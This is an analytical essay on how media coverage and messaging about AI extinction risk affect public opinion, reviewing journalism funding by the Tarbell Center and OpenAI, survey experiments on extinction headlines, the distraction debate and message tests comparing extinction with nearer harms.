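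Anand and colleagues also ran the crime stories as paid items from TruthExpress.de, an outlet they had invented. Readers of the true and false versions differed in knowledge by 23.7 points, compared with 33.3 when the stories appeared as the site's own news, so a campaign could apparently buy much of the effect. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* similarly found that unfamiliar outlets sway the opinions of people who read them about as much as established outlets do, so the near-zero results from Germany don't settle whether coverage changes opinion. The main limit on unknown outlets was that people avoided them, which is a good reason for a campaign to seek coverage in newspapers that people already read.

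### Who pays for AI reporting

Some donors who worry about AI pay for reporters at news outlets, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Most fellows receive between $75,000 and $120,000.

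The Center now also gives money directly to news organisations. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. NPR, the American public radio network, received the first grants. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that NPR got $480,000 for a video podcast, *Machine Gods*, and $250,000 for a desk that covers how AI intersects with politics, money and power. The Center's earlier grants totalled about $400,000 over four years.

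The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has received about $26 million, according to Manifund's entry on it in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with ties to the AI safety movement, gave 89% of it. The Future of Life Institute, which runs its own campaigns, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

That small share caused the biggest dispute. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani notes that the company was frustrated by the funding, not the reporting. Other critics argue that newsrooms are accepting free labour and biasing their coverage toward one ideology. The Washington Examiner makes this complaint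 in the headline *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

Cillian Crosson, the Center's director, responds that firewalls separate its donors from its work and the Center from the newsrooms. Fellows answer to their host's editors, and the Center says it picks them for journalistic excellence and knowledge of AI, regardless of ideology. It publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. Tani adds that fellows have written positive stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic, the company the Center's critics associate with its funders. He still thinks editors should hesitate before hosting reporters whose funder has a point of view. Semafor, where he works, once took a fellow and ended the arrangement within weeks.

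The firewalls are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, but they don't address agenda-setting. A newsroom with an extra AI reporter will run more stories about AI, which helps a donor who wants the public to think about AI, even if every article is fair. The experiment by King and colleagues suggests that the volume of coverage alone can matter. The Center also chooses its priorities, which include investigating how AI companies influence politics. Such stories may be valuable, but a donor with a different view of AI might have funded different ones.

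The AI industry pays for journalism too. OpenAI is giving another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to the Lenfest Institute's fellowship programme for newsrooms, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI helps fund Axios's expansion into several cities, and adds that Axios has editorial independence. OpenAI has also bought the show TBPN, which will report to OpenAI's head of communications but keep control of its guests and content. The Decoder calls those two promises contradictory. By comparison, a Tarbell fellow is a good deal further from the donor. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would help show whether that distance is enough.

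### False balance and amplification

A reporter who covers extinction risk has to decide how much space to give people who doubt it. Presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance, and coverage of climate change is the standard example. In a 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although climate scientists had by then largely agreed that people were contributing to it.

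Climate scientists had measurements of warming that was already under way, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence, and AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is to kill everyone. A story that quotes both sides may therefore be accurate, although campaigners sometimes suggest that AI coverage repeats the mistake made with climate change. But a reporter who presents only "AI will kill us" and "no, it won't" leaves out many of the worried experts. They put the chance near 10%, so they think AI probably won't kill everyone but still might.

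Other journalists worry more that repeated coverage makes an unproven claim seem established. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants. The Center wants attention on AI's current effects and is paying nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate them. Its criticism applies more to the chief executives than to Coxon, who had just left the industry. The Center is also setting an agenda by paying for the AI stories it considers most important.

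Reporters can avoid much of this by sticking to what they can check: who gave a warning, how likely they said the harm was, what they stand to gain, and how informed critics reply. These details take space, and news stories are short. Amodei's warning to the Security Council applied only if the world managed AI poorly. Borenstein's opening sentence left out that condition and said the executives were asking for controls "in order to save the world". The Associated Press version in Salina trimmed the sentence further, to "designing to save the world or at least its people", which makes the technology seem to be what will save everyone.

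## How headlines about extinction affect readers' worries

Most people who learned of the chief executives' warning to the Security Council probably saw a headline and a sentence or two. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how a few such headlines affect readers. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, mainly to test the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Their results also bear on the second link in the campaigners' chain, whether people who hear the warning believe it.

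### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be consistent across the three topics.

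Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each. In Study 2, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In Study 3, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions. The table shows how far readers of the extinction headlines differed from the control group.

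| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
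| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The difference would be 0.28 if 28 of every 100 readers raised their answer by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. Study 3 gave almost the same figure on the same scale, so the effect is probably real. It is also small, about a fifteenth of the scale's range.

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, three or four tests would probably still give a value below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they adjusted the P values upwards to allow for the number of tests. The adjustment raised the P value for the ten-point capability question in Study 3 from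 0.04 to 0.25, which is above the threshold.

Only one figure in the table, the −0.42 from Study 2, supports the distraction hypothesis. People in that study who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual limit of 0.05, and a value just below the limit would be only slightly stronger evidence. Study 3 is a better reason for doubt, because it found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 very unlikely among those participants. But they were all American, while half of Study 2's were British, and the main article doesn't report results separately for the two countries. Study 3 would therefore have missed a distraction effect that occurs only in British readers.

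The other six estimates for present harms are all increases, and one of them, in Study 1, remained statistically significant after the adjustment. Perhaps an alarming story about AI makes people slightly more suspicious of AI in general. Because the control group read nothing, comparing the groups can't show whether the mention of extinction mattered or whether any alarming news about AI would have had the same effect.

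In Study 3, participants rated catastrophes well below present harms on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the two about equally on impact. This is odd if they took extinction literally, since it would presumably matter more than misinformation. Some may have been thinking of a milder disaster or used the top of the scale for anything bad.

Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that their capability question mixed up what AI could do with what it will do, because they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something. Study 2 separated the two, but the article's text gives no figure for whether the extinction headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely within ten years. A treaty campaign would want to know that, because many people believe a technology could kill everyone but expect that it won't.

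Hoes and Gilardi also measured three outcomes that would be even more useful to campaigners: support for a petition on responsible AI development, signing a petition, and, in Study 2, support for AI governance and policies. The main article reports no results for any of them, but the data are public, so another researcher could check whether people who worried more also wanted more done about AI.

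### From worry to support for regulation

In a May 2024 survey experiment, American researchers had about 3,000 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. It also raised by 0.31 points their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but didn't reduce the demand for regulation.

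Headlines about extinction reduce enthusiasm for AI more than they increase support for regulating it. The length of the warning may also matter. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 55% of people who read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such warning.

The 2024 experiment is weaker evidence about extinction than its size suggests. Its risk article dealt mostly with errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who no longer learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't filter the control group this way because it had no article to read. The people left in the article groups were therefore more patient than those in the control group, and patient people may have different views on AI. Comparing the two article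 groups with each other largely avoids this problem, and their support for development differed by 0.91 points. However, the published results give identical figures for a separate question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (short for existential risk) describes a more direct test of warnings about catastrophe, which Johanna, a student at Oxford, ran for her master's degree. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

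The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles were small enough to be chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article. Readers of the fearful or the hopeful article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look up more information or talk to someone about the risks.

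Johanna explains the pattern by what readers felt and believed. Fear was associated with support for both regulation and a pause, but readers also backed regulation more when they thought it would work, and the hopeful article gave them more reason to think so. This suggests that campaigners should show that regulation can work, which is plausible advice because they often spend far longer on the danger than on whether a treaty could be enforced. But she randomly assigned articles, not feelings or beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to believe that it works. She also used only one article of each kind, so any other difference between them could have affected the results. She acknowledges that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

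In both experiments, a warning increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing alarming. Other arguments may work better, since existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test of 1,063 people. Neither experiment measured how much the issue would affect people's votes.

### Before-and-after tests

The largest reported shifts come from tests with no control group, in which researchers ask people for their views, show them something, and ask again. This design is cheap, but anyone who has just read an article about AI and extinction can guess which answer the researchers hope for the second time. Some people will also have thought harder about the question simply because somebody asked it twice.

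The Existential Risk Observatory, which later proposed the conditional treaty, ran two such tests. Georgiadis's *Paper summary* describes the first, which consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, using news articles and videos. After the article or video, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Two in five ranked AI higher in their list of extinction threats or added it to the list.

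The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which called for a shutdown of AI development, raised participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. Another Time essay, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4 points, one of the smallest increases. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on an eleven-point scale, depending on the item.

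The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. The Economist did well and Fox News mostly did badly, which matched how much participants said they trusted each outlet. Yet a Fox News video raised estimates of extinction risk by about as much as The Economist did, and two Time essays had very different effects though both appeared in the same magazine. The items also differed in length, format and author. With 50 people per item, the ranking could easily change if someone ran the test again.

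Before showing participants any articles, the Observatory's researchers asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) A later survey put awareness at 24%, although its report, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, warns that the number is not very meaningful by itself because some participants didn't take the questions seriously. The Observatory found participants through Prolific, an online survey platform. A reader of *Paper summary* pointed out that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

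A live event gives people much more than a headline does. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the audience took before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

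On average, the 89 people raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

The audience was very different from the public. People who chose to attend a March talk arguing that AI will kill everyone were probably worried already, and their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares reported the results, and one of them had given the talk. They acknowledge most of these limits, including the social pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. The answers were also in broad bands, so a move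 from just under 60% to just over it counted as a 20-point rise.

All these researchers measured opinions soon after the reading or the talk, and none measured them again weeks later. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. That estimate may be too high for a few headlines, since the jump in tweets that King and colleagues measured was gone within a week. A campaign that relies on one burst of coverage should probably assume that most of the extra worry will fade.

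### Newcomers and experts

The most useful result from Harvard is that people who knew less about the argument raised their estimates more. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten who rated their familiarity as expert level, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have affected the answers, and ten experts are very few. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a talk works by telling people something new. It implies that the effect of coverage will shrink as more people hear the argument, so the experiments of 2023 and 2024 may overstate the effect the same headlines would have today.

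Professional AI researchers' views might be even harder to change. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, a famous warning by Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired story that mentioned neither extinction nor AGI and was the baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

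Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that the author had drawn naive conclusions from a trend line. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews. He may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. An effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found would be very hard to detect in groups that small.

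Field also suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. For instance, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak, though (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation), and people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the Harvard survey, people who knew the arguments well before the talk gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them, which is some evidence against Field's explanation.

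### Do warnings distract people or institutions?

The distraction hypothesis looks weak when applied to individual readers. It predicts that people who read about extinction will care less about bias and job losses, but in most of the comparisons they cared as much or slightly more. Gilardi concludes that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". Hoes is more cautious than the title of her and Gilardi's article, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

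Psychologists have suggested that people have a finite pool of worry, so that fear of one thing leaves less for others, and Agar and Vilaça apply the phrase to superintelligence. The experiments don't test this well, even for individuals, because someone filling in a survey can give every risk ten out of ten. A ranking would test it better, because moving one item up means moving another down. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two studies, but the main article doesn't give the results. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of coverage.

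Critics of the campaigns mostly focus on institutions rather than survey answers. They say that companies, funders and governments have limited time and money, and that talk of extinction serves the interests of some of them. The journal Nature made this case in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A legislative committee that spends an afternoon on a superintelligence hearing can't spend that time on facial recognition, even if its voters are concerned about both.

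In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. According to this argument, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find most of the claims unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, though the paper's reasoning is easy enough to check.

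Swoboda and colleagues' answer on investment is persuasive. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after ChatGPT appeared, and the chatbot is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Their answer on executives is less persuasive. They argue that executives already had influence, and that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. But the heads of AI companies have publicly emphasized the dangers of theirs, as Amodei and Altman did at the United Nations, so the comparison doesn't explain what the critics find suspicious. A stronger argument is that frightening regulators would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could distract people by talking only about distant, abstract dangers and dismissing current harms.

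In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Warnings about extinction didn't drive present harms off the agenda in either case. But we can't tell from these cases how much more lawmakers would have done about those harms if nobody had raised extinction, and a critic could reply that California's legislature spent months on the bill Newsom vetoed.

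Early funding figures go against the simplest version of the claim that talk of extinction drains money from work on AI's present harms. If it did, grants for that work should have fallen after the extinction statement came out in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for efforts focused on current harms. Grants take months to arrange, so a shift might have shown up only later, and the totals might have grown even faster without the competition. Google searches for AI ethics also rose over that period, although a rough statistical model linked interest in extinction to less interest in copyright.

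Expertise may be scarcer than money, because a researcher who spends a career on superintelligence can't also spend it on medical algorithms. There is little sign that concern about extinction has taken over the field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common worries in a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In Field's much smaller survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many researchers apparently accept the concern when asked about it but don't raise it themselves. Neither survey measured what researchers work on, and a count of new doctoral projects or job advertisements would be a better test.

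The critics' case is strongest for governments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the extinction narrative already influences policy, and note that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution. This is reasonable, but heads of government attend few meetings on AI, and what they discuss there may shape what their officials do at home. However, Brookings found that by the Paris summit of 2025, attention had moved away from existential risk.

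Some trade-offs are unavoidable. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about current AI and nearly useless to someone worried about extinction. Other measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, could help with both. How much the two concerns conflict therefore depends on what campaigners ask for. A ban on superintelligence alone would do little about biased hiring software, while a licensing system for all powerful AI might cover some of it.

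Whether a shift in attention would be a loss also depends on how likely extinction is, which survey experiments can't settle. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that could end the species. By that standard, a regulator should give extinction some attention even if she thinks it very unlikely. But the rule doesn't determine how much, so a regulator with ten inspectors must still decide how many will check hiring software and how many will visit data centres. Price concedes that limited time and money force such choices, but he thinks people who work on both kinds of risk together would waste less of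 either.

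## Whether to argue from extinction or from nearer harms

Among people who want AI regulated because it might kill everyone, the main strategic dispute is whether campaigns should open with that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want campaigners to say plainly what they fear. Others would start with jobs, children or mental health, which more people already care about, and hope that laws passed for those reasons will also make extinction less likely.

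The two sides mostly agree about the danger. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with three co-authors, says that people like them "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". He and his co-authors think this makes them unusual, and that most of the public will reject the same warning.

### The case for plain speaking

Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for talking about extinction directly, one of which is honesty. They argue that someone who raises a concern he privately thinks is secondary tends to argue oddly, because he has to avoid his reasons for thinking so. Listeners notice, decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and stop trusting him. They have in mind people who fear superintelligence but talk about data centres' water use.

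This is a good argument against concealment, but it doesn't settle which harm campaigners should raise first. A campaigner who sincerely worries about unemployment isn't lying when she opens with it. She still has a practical problem, because the plan to build support on everyday harms and then extend it to extinction is public, and an opponent can quote it against anyone who claims to worry only about children.

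They also think hiding the subject is unnecessary. Soares has talked to elected officials since mid-2023 and reports that frank conversations about superintelligence went far better than attempts to redirect people to issues such as deepfakes. His evidence is his own meetings, including the dinner where an official turned out to be more alarmed than the other guests. These officials had agreed to meet him and could ask questions, unlike a voter reading a leaflet, so Soares could be right about officials even if extinction is a poor opening for the public.

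Their third reason is that superintelligence needs a different remedy. A law against deepfakes punishes whoever makes them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the only adequate remedy for superintelligence is to stop anyone from building it. They have watched acquaintances in Washington spend years drawing attention to chatbot-assisted bioterrorism, and as far as they can tell, this produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. They concede that the issues overlap somewhat and that pointing this out could win support. A critic could reply that talking about extinction hasn't produced a treaty either.

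Finally, time may be short. At the time, the heads of AI companies were predicting that AI would be better than humans at research within one to four years. If that is right, campaigners can't spend a decade leading people from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. But a short deadline could also favour arguing from nearer harms, because a campaign that needs a law within two years might do best with whatever argument already has the most support.

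### The message test of October 2025

Trippenbach and his co-authors tested their view on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores well if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least, and a score of zero means they picked it about equally often as each.

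Over 15 questions, a respondent saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). Forced choices reveal more than ratings do about someone who would give every message nine out of ten, because that person has to reject something.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored about the same, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

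The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the full results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A campaign aimed at students therefore has less reason to avoid it.

The paper names no funder. It came from the nonprofit Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, had already identified five groups "closest to advocacy". Seismic therefore had an interest in showing that the public could be mobilised, though not obviously by any particular theme.

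### Did the test measure mobilisation?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilise people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But nobody in the test did either. The paper also describes the question in two ways, once as which message would make respondents most likely to act and once as which they found most compelling. The answers may differ, since people can find a message compelling without acting on it or act on one they dislike.

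A ranking also can't show how much the messages differ in effect. Suppose a jobs message would get 11 people in 100 to write to their senator and an extinction message would get 10. If nearly everyone slightly preferred the jobs message, it would win a forced choice by a wide margin, but the campaign would gain only one more letter per 100 people. The test had no control group that read no message, so it can't show whether any of the 18 messages would have produced any extra letters.

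Averages also hide small groups of enthusiasts. If 95 people in 100 thought the extinction message was the worst of the four, but the other five thought it was the best and volunteered every weekend, it would come last in the test. It might still be the right message for PauseAI, which depends on volunteers. A campaign that needs a majority of voters should give more weight to the 95.

Each theme also had only three messages. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, in which a user says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. One clumsy message could have hurt the extinction theme in the same way. The ranking of the 18 messages is probably reliable, since it is based on about 16,000 choices, but the ranking of the themes is less reliable.

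The researchers' focus groups raise a problem for their conclusion about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore lead people to retrain rather than write to a senator.

A British experiment on other subjects gives better evidence of how persuasion relates to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people for about seven minutes on average and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one and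 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral.

The researchers found no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition, but in the second study it was the least effective way to get them to sign.

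Those correlations are uncertain because they rest on so few data points. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.55 in the first study and near 0.8 in the second. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that opinion and action are unrelated, but it shows that researchers who want to know what makes people act should measure action.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI campaign may need one message for newcomers and another for sympathisers who have never acted. The experiment also suggests that the choice of technique matters less than campaigners think, at least for easy actions, because all eight strategies worked and the gap between best and worst was 7.5 points. But the experiment didn't compare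 arguments from different harms, only techniques such as appealing to emotion or helping someone plan when to act.

### Do people turn away from talk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why arguments from extinction did poorly. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. And they engage more with information that relates to their own lives (the self-reference effect). A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming her child, but nothing in her experience resembles a takeover by machines.

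The paper acknowledges that all this is inferred from research on other topics. The first explanation is the weakest. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues published *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and found little or no effect. Newcomers at the Harvard talk also didn't behave as the theory predicts. Most raised their estimates of the risk, and Kestin and Soares report that the newcomers' confidence in those estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. But the newcomers had chosen to attend, so they may be less defensive than most people.

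The second explanation is reasonable, but it applies to job losses too. Someone who can't picture AI progressing rapidly will also doubt that it could soon replace most office workers.

The self-reference effect is more convincing, though nuclear weapons look like a counterexample, because millions of people protested against a war that had never happened and might have killed everyone. Trippenbach and his co-authors answer that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, extinction could become a better argument once people can point to a real event that resembles the start of it.

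They also cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This is suggestive, but it mostly compares the response to a statement with the response to a tragedy. People may have been searching for news about Raine's case rather than for a cause to join.

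*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that stories need somebody to rescue if they are to move people, and total extinction leaves nobody. It also cites Seismic's survey as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings. But Trippenbach and his co-authors, who cite the same survey, describe such concern as steady at around 60%. The two accounts probably rely on different survey questions. Even if concern did fall, the warnings may not have caused it, because people also got used to chatbots over those two years.

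### Fear and the ability to act

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Messages meant to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. The typical person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than roughly 61% of those who didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

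Frightening messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a repeated one, such as exercising. An AI campaign that uses fear should therefore probably ask for one email and explain how it could help. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is frightening, but it doesn't tell readers what they can do.

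The comparison with health is limited because a smoker can cut her own risk by quitting, while nobody can lower the risk of extinction much by acting alone. An AI campaign has to convince people that enough others will join and that governments will respond, which is harder than telling them where to get a vaccine. Johanna's experiment is consistent with this, since her hopeful article won at least as much support for a regulator as the frightening one.

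Climate change is closer to AI because it also needs collective action. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. The researchers then had trees planted for participants who kept at a tedious task of picking out numbers on a screen. None of the interventions increased effort on this task, and the gloomy facts reduced it.

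Gloom may therefore help with the campaigners' first step, getting people to pass on a warning, but hurt later, when they need people to give up their time. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Several other interventions also reduced effort, so the cause may have been tiredness from doing an extra exercise rather than gloom. Searching a screen for numbers, the task used to measure effort, is also not much like writing to a senator, which people can do while they are still alarmed.

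### From current problems to future ones

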